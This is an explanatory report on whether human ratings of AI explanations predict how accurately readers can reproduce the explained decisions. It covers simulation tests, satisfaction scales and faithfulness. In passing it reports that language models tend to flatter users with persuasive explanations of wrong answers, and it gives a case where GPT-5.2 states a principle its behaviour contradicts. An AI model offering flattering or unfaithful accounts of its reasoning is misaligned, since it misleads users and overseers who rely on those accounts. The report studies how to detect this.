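# Do human ratings of an explanation predict how accurately others can reproduce the decision it explains?

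## Rating an explanation and reproducing a decision from it

An explanation of an AI system's decision is a text, picture or table meant to show people why the system made it. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant might get a paragraph about income and existing debt. A classifier that names the bird in a photograph might highlight the wing. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds such explanations, still disagree about how to tell a good one from a bad one.

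One way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people to score it, for example on clarity, or to pick the best of several. These people are raters, and their judgements are ratings. Another way is to give the explanation to someone who does not know what the system decided and ask them to name the decision. This person is a reader, and the system is the explained model. Reproduction accuracy is the share of cases in which readers name the decision the model made.

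Ratings are easier to collect than measurements of reproduction accuracy, since a rater needs only the explanation and a question about it, so it would be convenient to use ratings instead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested for a correlation between the two on the smaller classifiers of their day and found no evidence of one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, treats a positive correlation as established.

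The word "predict" has two meanings in this literature. Readers predict what a model will decide, and ratings may or may not predict how well readers do. The second meaning is statistical. Suppose readers name the right decision 80 times in 100 from explanations rated 6, and 55 times in 100 from explanations rated 3. Ratings then predict accuracy, because someone who knows the rating can forecast readers' success better than someone who doesn't. If readers are right 70 times in 100 at both ratings, the rating is useless for this purpose. Ratings can predict accuracy even if whatever pleased the raters didn't cause the readers to succeed.

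### What raters judge

Clarity is about how easily a person takes the explanation in. In a questionnaire by Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, the item for it reads "The information is clear and easy to understand." Clarity differs from brevity. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, list clarity and perceived simplicity as separate dimensions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. (Most of their ratings come from a language model playing roles such as manager or end user, but they took the dimensions from earlier work on human users.)

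Logical soundness is about whether an explanation's steps follow from one another. *CARRE* (2026), a paper on customers about to leave a company, defines the related idea of coherence as logical consistency between the stated reason and the recommended plan. A rater can check this without knowing anything about the explained model. An explanation may therefore be logically consistent even if it relies on premises the model never used.

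Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define cognitive load as the mental effort a person feels in doing the task, so lower is better here. Their paper, *Translate Policy to Language*, is about training language models to write explanations. Participants first tried to name the right answer from several explanations of the same problem, then voted for the most logically sound explanation, the one that took the least effort and the most actionable one.

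Hase and Bansal asked their raters a rather different question: "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told people to give a high score whenever the explanation showed the model's reasons, even if the model had got the case wrong. This question is at least about the model, but the ratings are still impressions, since raters cannot look inside the model to check whether an explanation is faithful (reflects what really produced the decision) or merely plausible. A result for one of these questions may not hold for the others, and "human ratings" in the title of a study can mean answers to any of them.

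The form of the answer also matters. Raters using a scale can give every explanation a low score, but when they vote for the best one, an explanation can win even if all of them are terrible. Yang and colleagues report the share of participants who chose each method as best, so their figures rank the methods against one another but don't measure how good any of them is on its own.

### Two senses of actionability

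Actionability needs separate treatment, because researchers use the word for two things that have little to do with each other.

Yang and colleagues call an explanation actionable if a person knows which answer to select after reading it. This selection sense is very close to the reader's own task, so of all the ratings it should predict reproduction accuracy best. But it measures how easily a reader settles on an answer, and, as Yang and colleagues also note, a reader can settle easily on the wrong one.

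For Singh and colleagues, an explanation is actionable if people can use it to work out what to do to change the decision, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. The two most relevant of the seven items in their questionnaire cover whether the person can identify at least one feasible action and break it into explicit steps. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot to give actionable explanations to people at high risk of heart disease. They worry about advice that would change the prediction but harm the patient, such as intensive outdoor running for an 80-year-old with a heart condition. In *CARRE*, raters also judge whether a company could feasibly carry out the recommended action.

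An explanation can be actionable in one sense but not the other. If a loan model rejects every applicant under 21 and its explanation gives that rule, any reader can name the decision for a 19-year-old, but the applicant can do nothing about it except wait. If a health model's explanation only gives advice to walk more and eat less salt, anybody could act on it, but a reader could not tell whether the model had put the patient at high or low risk. A high score for actionability in the recourse sense therefore gives little reason to expect that readers can reproduce the decision accurately, and a study that reports "actionability" without the wording of the question leaves it unclear which sense was rated.

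### What readers do

Readers do one of two tasks, both from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output.

Reproducing a decision from its explanation can be trivial. Some explanations include the decision or reveal it through their wording (researchers call this leakage), so the reader only has to copy it. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing participants on different cases from the ones explained. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, guessed its output on new inputs, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and guessed again. Any improvement had to come from learning something general about the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, kept the explanation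 next to the test case but made it reveal less about the decision. Their 200 participants saw a curve with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether a simulated AI would label it Class A or Class B. They received feedback on 20 practice trials but not on the 20 scored trials.

In counterfactual simulation, a reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output on an altered version of the input. One of Hase and Bansal's items is a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," which the model had classified as positive. The altered version replaced "pretty much sucks" with "mostly just bothers" and "has" with "looks". One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that pushed the model towards positive. Both words remained in the altered version, so a reader relying on the list should predict that the output would stay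 positive, which it did. Among the people who saw that explanation or one other kind, 3 of 6 guessed correctly before seeing it and 5 of 6 did afterwards.

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally used this name for a different task, in which the reader says what must change in the input to produce a desired output. That task tests actionability in the sense of recourse, and its answers can be marked right or wrong. Hase and Bansal instead had readers predict the output for inputs that had already been edited, because this is easier to run at scale, and more recent studies have followed them. As a result, the task readers are usually given no longer tests whether they could find a way to change the decision.

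A study that asks readers to predict a model's answers from an explanation must decide how much of their own knowledge they should use. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), readers see a model's explanation of its answer to whether a monkey would outlive a human, then guess its answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some people thought the explanation was enough to determine the second answer, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it was not, because it didn't mention turtles or sharks. The paper has readers follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, and it excludes cases on which the explanation settles nothing. Hase and Bansal instead made people guess every time, so that an explanation covering very few cases could not earn a high score on those few alone. Percentages from the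 two designs are therefore not comparable.

Reproduction accuracy on its own also gives no indication of whether the explanation did anything, since a reader might have guessed the decision without it. Hence the accuracy gain:

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The gain can be negative, when an explanation misleads people who would otherwise have guessed right. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, give figures that show why the subtraction matters. They asked 28 people to guess a language model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, of several types. For questions that swapped a word like "all" for a word like "some", accuracy was 0.84 with the explanation and 0.82 without, a gain of 0.02. For questions that overturned an assumption of the original, accuracy was only 0.40 with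 the explanation, but it had been 0.36 before, a gain of 0.04. The questions with by far the higher accuracy had the smaller gain. (With 100 questions of each type, the difference between those two gains is two questions, so nothing hangs on it beyond the arithmetic.)

Ratings could predict how accurately people reproduce a decision without predicting how much the explanation improves their accuracy. For example, raters may prefer explanations of easy cases, where everyone would guess the decision correctly anyway. If an explanation is meant to help, its rating should predict the improvement, but many studies report only accuracy.

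The same subtraction works when the reader is a machine. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) have one language model guess another's answers with and without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains two models to imitate the explained one, but gives only one of them explanations to learn from.

### The model's decision and the correct answer

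Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that in forward simulation the reader should name the model's output "regardless of the true output". *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, separately measures whether participants identify the bird correctly and whether they foresee the model's mistakes, since a participant can do either without the other.

The more accurate a model is, the more of its decisions a person can reproduce just by answering correctly, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal's review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a person who can tell a good review from a bad one but ignores the explanation would match about 81% of its decisions on a random sample. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, which would lower that person's score to 50%. Hong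 and Roth relied on instructions in their study of human readers. They called the model a "robot" and told participants to guess the robot's answer even where they thought it wrong or unreasonable.

### A shopkeeper's discount

Yang and colleagues print one questionnaire item in full, and it shows how much depends on the scoring. A shopkeeper sells an article at a 5% discount and still earns a profit of 31.1%. Participants had to say what the profit would have been without the discount, choosing from 38, 27.675, 30, "Data Inadequate" and "None of These", or they could tick "Not Sure".

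Let the cost be $C$ and the full price $S$. The discounted price is $0.95S$, and it equals the cost plus 31.1%, so $0.95S = 1.311C$. The profit at full price is then

$$\frac{S}{C} - 1 = \frac{1.311}{0.95} - 1 = 0.38$$

or 38%, the first option.

The explanation that participants read introduces $C$ and $S$, writes the discounted price as $0.95S$ and sets up both profit equations correctly. It then solves for the cost incorrectly, giving $C = (0.95S - 0.311S)/0.311$ instead of $0.95S/1.311$ (about $0.72S$). The next line gives $C = 2.978S$, which would mean that the shopkeeper paid almost three times the full price. Even the faulty formula gives only about $2.05S$. Substituting $2.978S$ into the final equation gives a loss of 66%, but the explanation ends with a profit of 33.1%, which is not among the options.

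The explanation has defined symbols, numbered quantities and a series of equations, so a rater who skims it may well find it clear, but one who checks the algebra will not call it sound.

Participants had to say which answer they thought the explanation was "leading to". Someone who follows the explanation gets 33.1%, doesn't find it on the list and picks "None of These". Someone who ignores the explanation and does the calculation themselves picks 38. Yang and colleagues scored the replies against the dataset's correct answer, so only the person who ignored the explanation is marked correct.

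Now suppose that some model had really reasoned in this way and had chosen "None of These". Scoring against that model's decision turns the result around:

| What the reader does | Choice | Against the correct answer (38) | Against a model that chose "None of These" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the explanation | None of These | no match | match |
| Solves the problem alone | 38 | no help from the explanation, but a match | no match |
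| Gives up | Not Sure | no match | no match |

For mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues treat the correct answer as the decision that the explanation should convey, so their scoring is consistent with their aim. But a reader's own skill at percentages then counts towards the explanation's score.

The imagined model also shows that ratings and reproduction accuracy can disagree even when neither the rater nor the reader makes a mistake. If a model reasons badly, an accurate account of its reasoning will be unsound. The rater is right to mark it down, even though the reader correctly reproduces the decision by answering "None of These". We should therefore expect some disagreement whenever the explained model is often wrong.

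### Single explanations and whole methods

Whether ratings predict accuracy may also depend on what is compared. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two methods each produce 100 explanations. Raters give method A an average of 6 out of 7, and its readers name the model's decision 80% of the time. Method B gets an average of 4, and its readers do so 60% of the time. In a comparison of the two methods, ratings predict accuracy, since the higher-rated method also has the more accurate readers.

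Half of method A's explanations got a rating of 7 and the other half a 5, while half of method B's got a 5 and the other half a 3.

| | Rating 7 | Rating 5 | Rating 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, readers correct | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | none | 80% |
| Method B, readers correct | none | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Both together | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Within method A, readers reproduce decisions exactly as accurately from explanations rated 5 as from those rated 7, and the same is true within method B. So at the item level, ratings don't predict which of two explanations from the same method will help a reader more.

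The bottom row pools all 200 explanations, and its accuracy increases from 60% to 80% as the rating rises. That increase comes entirely from the difference between A and B, so it isn't evidence that ratings predict success for single explanations.

Ratings can also predict accuracy within each method but be higher for the less accurate method. Suppose method C's explanations have an average rating of 6, and readers reproduce the decision correctly 70% of the time from those rated 7 and 50% of the time from those rated 5. Method D's explanations average 4, with 90% accuracy for those rated 5 and 70% for those rated 3. Within each method, accuracy is 20 points higher for the higher-rated explanations. But overall accuracy is 60% for C and 80% for D, so choosing the method with the higher average rating would mean choosing the less accurate one.

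Which level matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing one explanation method for all its customers needs the method-level result. A loan officer with a single explanation, or a developer who generates ten explanations and keeps the one raters like best, needs the item-level result.

Item-level studies can also draw on more data than method-level studies, with hundreds of pairs of rating and guess. Hase and Bansal estimated how much a reader's chance of guessing correctly changes when the rating rises from 4 to 5. They repeated the analysis with each person's ratings rescaled, since one person's 5 may be another's 3. Method-level studies have only one data point per method, and they usually compare a handful of methods. Yang and colleagues compared three in their human study. If ratings and accuracy were unrelated, three methods would still rank in the same order on both one time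 in six.

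## The case for relying on raters

The simplest argument for relying on raters is that some of them have almost reproduced the decision by the time they rate the explanation. Suppose a rater reads an explanation of how a model answered a multiple-choice question and says she now knows which option to select. A test of reproduction accuracy would only add a check of whether her option matches the model's. If explanations rarely mislead people about which option the model chose, that check will rarely find a mismatch.

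A lot depends on that "if". Let $a$ be the share of readers who feel they know the answer, $c$ the share of those readers who are right, and $g$ the share who are right among everyone else. Then

$$\text{reproduction accuracy} = ac + (1-a)g$$

As an invented example, if readers who feel they know the answer are right with probability $c = 0.9$ and the others with probability $g = 0.3$, accuracy is 0.60 when half the readers feel they know and 0.78 when 80% do. Asking people whether they know the answer therefore ranks explanations correctly, provided $c$ is about the same for all the explanations. If another explanation makes 90% of readers feel they know the answer but only half of those readers are right, its accuracy is 0.48, yet raters would still rank it first.

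Ratings are also easier to collect for every draft of a design than the results of a simulation test, which requires a record of the model's decisions, a set of new or altered inputs, and guesses from people who haven't seen the explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study by Gedikli and colleagues that compared ten types of explanation through users' ratings of satisfaction and transparency. For systems whose users are AI experts or specialists in some field, the survey treats satisfaction as the main thing to evaluate during the design cycle.

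People are also the audience for explanations, so their reactions matter in their own right. According to the survey, Lage and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. Someone who gives up halfway through an explanation won't reproduce much from it, so a rating that reflects impatience is relevant to how accurately people can reproduce the decision. On this view, ratings should at least identify the explanations that nobody can follow.

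### The explanation satisfaction scale

One widely used questionnaire for such ratings is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. They separate it from an explanation's goodness, which independent researchers judge with a yes-or-no checklist. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. (The checklist has an item on actionability in yet another sense, namely whether the explanation helps a person know how to use the software.)

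The scale has eight statements, and users mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5. They cover whether the user understands how the system works and whether the explanation:

- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the system
- is useful for the user's goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets the user judge when to trust it

None of the statements is about a particular decision or what the system would do next. The one about understanding comes closest to the reader's task, but a user can agree with it without ever having tried to predict anything.

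Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in two ways. First, they asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to judge whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the item about irrelevant details confusing, and it was left out of the final scale. Agreement that the items were valid, on a scale from -1 to +1, averaged 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among participants with doctorates. The paper cites a guideline of at least 0.50, but Hoffman and colleagues consider the agreement reasonably high for their sample size. The second check was Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.86. It measures how far the answers to different items rise and fall together, so it can be high even if the answers are unrelated to how well anyone predicts a system.

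The second check is more interesting because it touches on whether raters mark down an explanation that is clear but false. Eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and directions on a phone. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasts is easy to follow but wrong: computers look up past hurricanes that started in the same place and pick the path that most of them took. In the good explanation, computers divide the atmosphere into small regions and calculate how each affects its neighbours.

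On average, the volunteers did give the bad explanations lower scores, 30.00 points against 42.75 for the good ones. The difference was large but, with eight raters, it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Scores for the bad explanations also varied much more (a standard deviation of 11.46 against 3.40), so some volunteers probably rated them fairly well. Without scores for each topic, we can't tell how the hurricane explanation did. The average of 42.75 also seems too high, because eight items with a maximum of 5 points each can't add up to more than 40. The volunteers may have used a longer version of the scale.

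Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, meaning that it measures satisfaction and that better explanations get higher scores. They add that it is "very easy to administer and score". They also hypothesize that satisfying explanations improve users' performance, in which they include correctly predicting what the AI will do, but their experiments don't test this. They recommend measuring users' understanding separately, and one of the methods they list is a prediction task in which people also give their confidence and their reasons.

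*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only when they are justified. A good explanation of a bad model might leave users less satisfied than before.

The scale is still in use. Hoffman and colleagues published a journal version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI*, in 2023, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all its participants the eight items, lightly reworded.

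In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios on qualities such as feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Scenarios rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others and on overall satisfaction. Researchers who rely on raters can therefore use a short questionnaire and lose little information. But when a study finds that an explanation scores better on logic, effort and clarity, the three results may all reflect the same difference.

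### Votes from people who have just guessed

The most favourable evidence for ratings comes from Yang and colleagues, because they collected votes and guesses from the same people about the same explanations. They recruited 45 participants with backgrounds in engineering, chemistry, machine learning and economics, and gave each of them three randomly chosen problems from MathQA, a collection of multiple-choice maths word problems. For each problem, participants read explanations from different methods in random order, guessed the answer after each one, and then voted on logic, mental effort and actionability.

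The study compared explanations from Yang and colleagues' own method with explanations from models trained by two existing techniques, ReFT and DPO.

| Method | Accuracy of guesses | Most logical | Least effort | Most actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.892 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ReFT | 0.635 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.591 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The method with the most accurate readers won every vote. Across the three methods, the correlation between accuracy and votes for logic is above 0.99, but a correlation this high is almost automatic when one method is far ahead on both measures and the other two are close together. For example, the correlation between accuracy and votes for actionability is 0.97, even though those votes rank ReFT and DPO in the opposite order from accuracy.

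That reversal rests on gaps too small to mean much. If everyone answered every question, each method received 135 guesses, so ReFT and DPO differ by about six guesses in accuracy. They differ by about three votes in actionability. Neither gap is big enough to show which method is better, so the study can't show whether votes would pick out the better of two similar methods. It does show that raters can spot a method whose readers do much better than the rest.

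More surprisingly, the winner's lead was smallest on actionability, the rating closest to the reader's own task. Perhaps this is because participants who have worked out the answer from one explanation will find any other explanation that reaches the same answer just as easy to act on, which makes their vote close to arbitrary.

Ratings would probably predict less well in ordinary use than they did here, for two reasons. First, the participants voted right after trying to get an answer out of each explanation, so they knew which ones had left them stuck. Someone who fills in a satisfaction questionnaire may never have tried. Second, the participants saw several explanations of the same problem. If two led to 38% and another led to a number that wasn't among the options, they could easily tell which one was wrong. A customer who gets only one explanation of a decision can't make that comparison.

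The same design also affects the accuracy figures, because a person who reads a good explanation first can reuse its answer when guessing from the next one. Yang and colleagues report no guesses made without an explanation, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations improved accuracy.

Yang and colleagues report only the totals for each method. But each person who voted for an explanation also made a guess from it, so the data could provide item-level evidence on whether people guessed correctly more often from the explanations they voted for.

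They also warn that a very clear explanation may "still lead to an incorrect prediction", which in the formula above means that $a$ is high while $c$ is low. Their results don't show this happening on a large scale, but they clearly thought the test was still needed in addition to the vote.

A second set of ratings in the same paper shows how easily researchers can mistake ratings for a measure of how accurately people infer a decision. To train their models, Yang and colleagues had a language model write "preferred" explanations that argued for the correct answer and "rejected" ones that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Twelve people rated a 5% sample on a scale from 1 to 4, giving preferred explanations an average of 3.53 and rejected ones 2.26. The main text calls this a rating of "decision inferability" and concludes that the preferred explanations significantly improve people's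 accuracy in inferring the decision.

The appendix describes a different scale, on which 1 means unreadable, 2 means readable but unreasonable, 3 means reasonable but unnatural, and 4 means natural and human-like. This scale doesn't measure whether raters can infer a decision, and they don't have to name one in the sample question. If the raters used this scale, the averages show that people find arguments for correct answers more reasonable and natural than arguments for wrong ones. This ability is useful for filtering out bad explanations of correct answers. But a rejected explanation may point clearly to its wrong answer, and if a model had given that answer, readers might have no trouble reproducing it.

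### Chess masters and unseen positions

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) also supports relying on raters, by comparing their preferences with a computed score. Press and Golubev aimed to explain why a chess engine ranks one move above another. Their explanations consist of motifs, which are statements that are true or false of a given board, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A language model writes each motif as a short program.

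To score a motif, Press and Golubev use the engine Stockfish to play on from the starting position in several ways. The motif should be true of boards that follow the best move and keep its advantage. It should be false of boards that follow a weaker move, and of "nearby negatives", which begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a weaker move later. They run the program on eight boards of each kind that the language model has not seen. The generalization score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds.

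Taking the lowest makes the score strict. Suppose the motif is "Black has a pawn on d6", which is true of all eight good boards and false of all eight boards that follow the weaker move. If the pawn is also on d6 in all eight nearby negatives, the motif correctly classifies 16 of the 24 boards but scores zero. It describes a detail of the position that has little to do with the advantage.

Fifteen titled players then judged explanations of chess positions (the study's Go explanations had no human raters). Each question showed two positions and two explanations, one from Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, and one from prompting the same language model directly. Without seeing the scores or the names of the methods, the players chose the explanation that better accounted for why one position was better for White or Black. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 60.8% of 232 choices.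 The 95% confidence interval, 49.8% to 71.5%, just includes the 50% expected by chance.

The masters often disagreed with one another, though, and this limits how well any score could match their choices. When two of them judged the same question, they chose the same explanation 63% of the time. Suppose that each master picks the explanation that most masters would favour with the same probability $p$ on every question. Two masters agree when both pick it or neither does, so

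$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $p \approx 0.75$. Even a score that always identified the masters' favourite would then match only about 75% of their choices. Against that ceiling, 60.8% looks more respectable.

Press and Golubev deal with the disagreement by looking at questions on which at least 75% of the players agreed. Players preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 68.4% of the 133 choices on these questions, and in 77.5% of the 71 choices on questions where they were unanimous. On the questions with at least 75% agreement, players preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 63.7% of choices when the two scores differed by at least 0.25, in 73.2% when they differed by at least 0.5, and in 76.9% when they differed by at least 0.75.

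The rise does not extend to the smallest gaps. Players chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time across all gaps, but 63.7% of the time when the gap was at least 0.25. So they must have chosen it more than 68.4% of the time when the gap was under 0.25, where the score hardly separates the two explanations. That is hard to explain if they were responding to whatever the score measures. The numbers are small, so this may be noise, but then the rise from 63.7% to 76.9% may be noise too.

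In every question, players chose between an explanation from BinProp and one from direct prompting, and BinProp's explanations usually have the higher scores. They chose BinProp's explanation 59.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as they chose the higher-scoring one. So they may also have liked something else about BinProp's explanations, such as a focus on king safety rather than the location of one pawn.

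The generalization score comes from a program that checks the boards and doesn't use the text that the players saw, so it doesn't measure a reader's accuracy. The closest human equivalent would be someone who takes the motif literally, applies it to a new board without error, and says whether the advantage is still there. Real readers would have to work out from a sentence what counts as, say, pressure on the king. Press and Golubev also point out that the score measures how well an idea separates favourable from unfavourable positions, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

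Still, the score seems to capture something about good chess. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and evaluators built from higher-scoring sets tended to agree more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). This is some evidence that experts prefer explanations whose ideas also apply to new positions. To show that such explanations also help readers predict more accurately, a study would have to give players an explanation and a new position and ask them to predict the engine's choice.

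### A correlation described as established

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) refers to "the established positive correlation between Simulatability and human evaluation of explanation utility". Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, later reprinted the paper and also treats the correlation as established. Simulatability is another name for what reproduction accuracy measures, so this sounds like a direct answer to whether ratings predict it. If the correlation did exist, much of this report would be unnecessary.

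The sentence has no citation. The two sentences before it cite three works, and later papers give some idea of what two of them found. One is Chen and colleagues' study with the monkey and the turtles. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it showed that models do not explain themselves consistently when the input changes. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were, which counts against the claim.

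*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) credits another 2020 paper by Hase and colleagues, separate from *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with showing that automated measures of simulatability have "moderate to high correlation with human scores", both for experts and for crowdworkers. But the passage is about replacing human predictors with trained models, so the human scores are presumably people's results on the prediction task. If so, the correlation is between models' and people's results on that task and doesn't involve ratings of explanations.

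Sun and colleagues cite the third work, by Pruthi and colleagues, for the similar point that a trained model can approximate human understanding in these tests.

This also fits how Sun and colleagues used the claim. They took an imitating model's gain from explanations as a sign of how useful the explanations would be to people, so they needed evidence that a model's success with explanations correlates with people's success. The thesis defines utility as whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions, and treats how convincing it seems separately. Under that definition, "human evaluation of explanation utility" does not have to mean ratings.

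Even the claim about models and people needs care. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found that a trained model can identify promising explanations, but warns that the model's accuracy does not directly measure how useful an explanation is to a human. Hase and Bansal, in a study the thesis cites on utility, found that people's ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped.

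## The case for testing prediction directly

The opposing view is that the only way to find out whether an explanation informs people is to test what they can do with it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) define understanding a model's rules as being able to apply them to predict its output. On this view, someone who loves an explanation but predicts no better than before has learned nothing from it about the model.

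### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it," and proposed three levels of evaluation instead. Colin and colleagues build on their work.

In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real job. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and researchers measure how good the diagnoses are. This is expensive, but it tests the system on its intended task. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified version of the task, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use no human participants and instead compute a property, such as how few features a model uses, as a stand-in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have validated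 the property.

Doshi-Velez and Kim class both forward simulation and choosing the better of two explanations as human-grounded tasks, so they don't rank prediction above approval. They do, however, call choosing between explanations a "basic face-validity test", meaning it checks whether an explanation looks right.

They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. Someone who claims that doctors diagnose better with an explanation should test doctors. By the same rule, a vote can support the claim that people prefer an explanation, but not the claim that the explanation shows them how a model decides. They leave open which simpler measures can replace which real tasks.

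### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

A more direct argument against relying on approval comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already separated explanations that describe a model from explanations that persuade people. Jacovi and Goldberg added a rule: researchers who want to know whether an explanation is faithful should not ask people to judge its quality. The argument goes:

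1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision.
2. Raters cannot observe that process.
3. So raters' approval measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful.

One example from the literature is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on reasons the model never used.

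Researchers don't agree on what a model's reasoning process is, which makes the definition of faithfulness less clear than it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can fail on any limited set of inputs. Suppose one classifier tells huskies from wolves by their faces and another by the snow in the background. If every husky in the photos stands in snow and no wolf does, the two classifiers agree on every photo, though they would disagree about a husky on grass. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

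*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Researchers, like raters, can't observe the process behind a decision, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

People can know enough about a model to catch a false explanation and still need a true one. This weakens Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. A loan officer who has watched a model approve several applicants with heavy debts can reject the explanation that it refuses everyone in debt. But she is checking the explanation against the model's other decisions, which is close to what readers do in a prediction test. A rater who sees only one case and its explanation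 has no other decisions to check it against.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They used the step-by-step text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 write before answering simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences was the influential one. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

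In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts to write about what it should find first. The natural guess is an earlier sentence that already gives the length of a sprint.

This supports Jacovi and Goldberg, but only for a narrow kind of influence. A person could miss the role of the "Hmm" sentence and still know how the model gets to 540 metres a week.

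Even if raters can't observe the process at all, and so can't measure faithfulness directly, their ratings could still predict it, just as a shopper may be able to judge a melon's ripeness by its smell without seeing inside. Ratings would predict faithfulness if convincing explanations tended to be faithful, and only experiments can show whether they do. With language models, there is some reason to doubt it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that these models tend to flatter users and are trained to write coherent, helpful text, so people often find their explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. If nearly every explanation sounds plausible, ratings can't do much to separate the faithful ones from the rest.

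### Accurate readers and faithful explanations

If ratings don't measure faithfulness, perhaps reproduction accuracy does. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses it in exactly this way, with a language model as the reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Their measure divides the accuracy gain by the largest gain possible:

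$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If readers predict correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% of the time with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement.

In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A rater could easily find the principle sensible, but a prediction test can catch the inconsistency, because a reader who applied the principle to the second case would predict the wrong choice.

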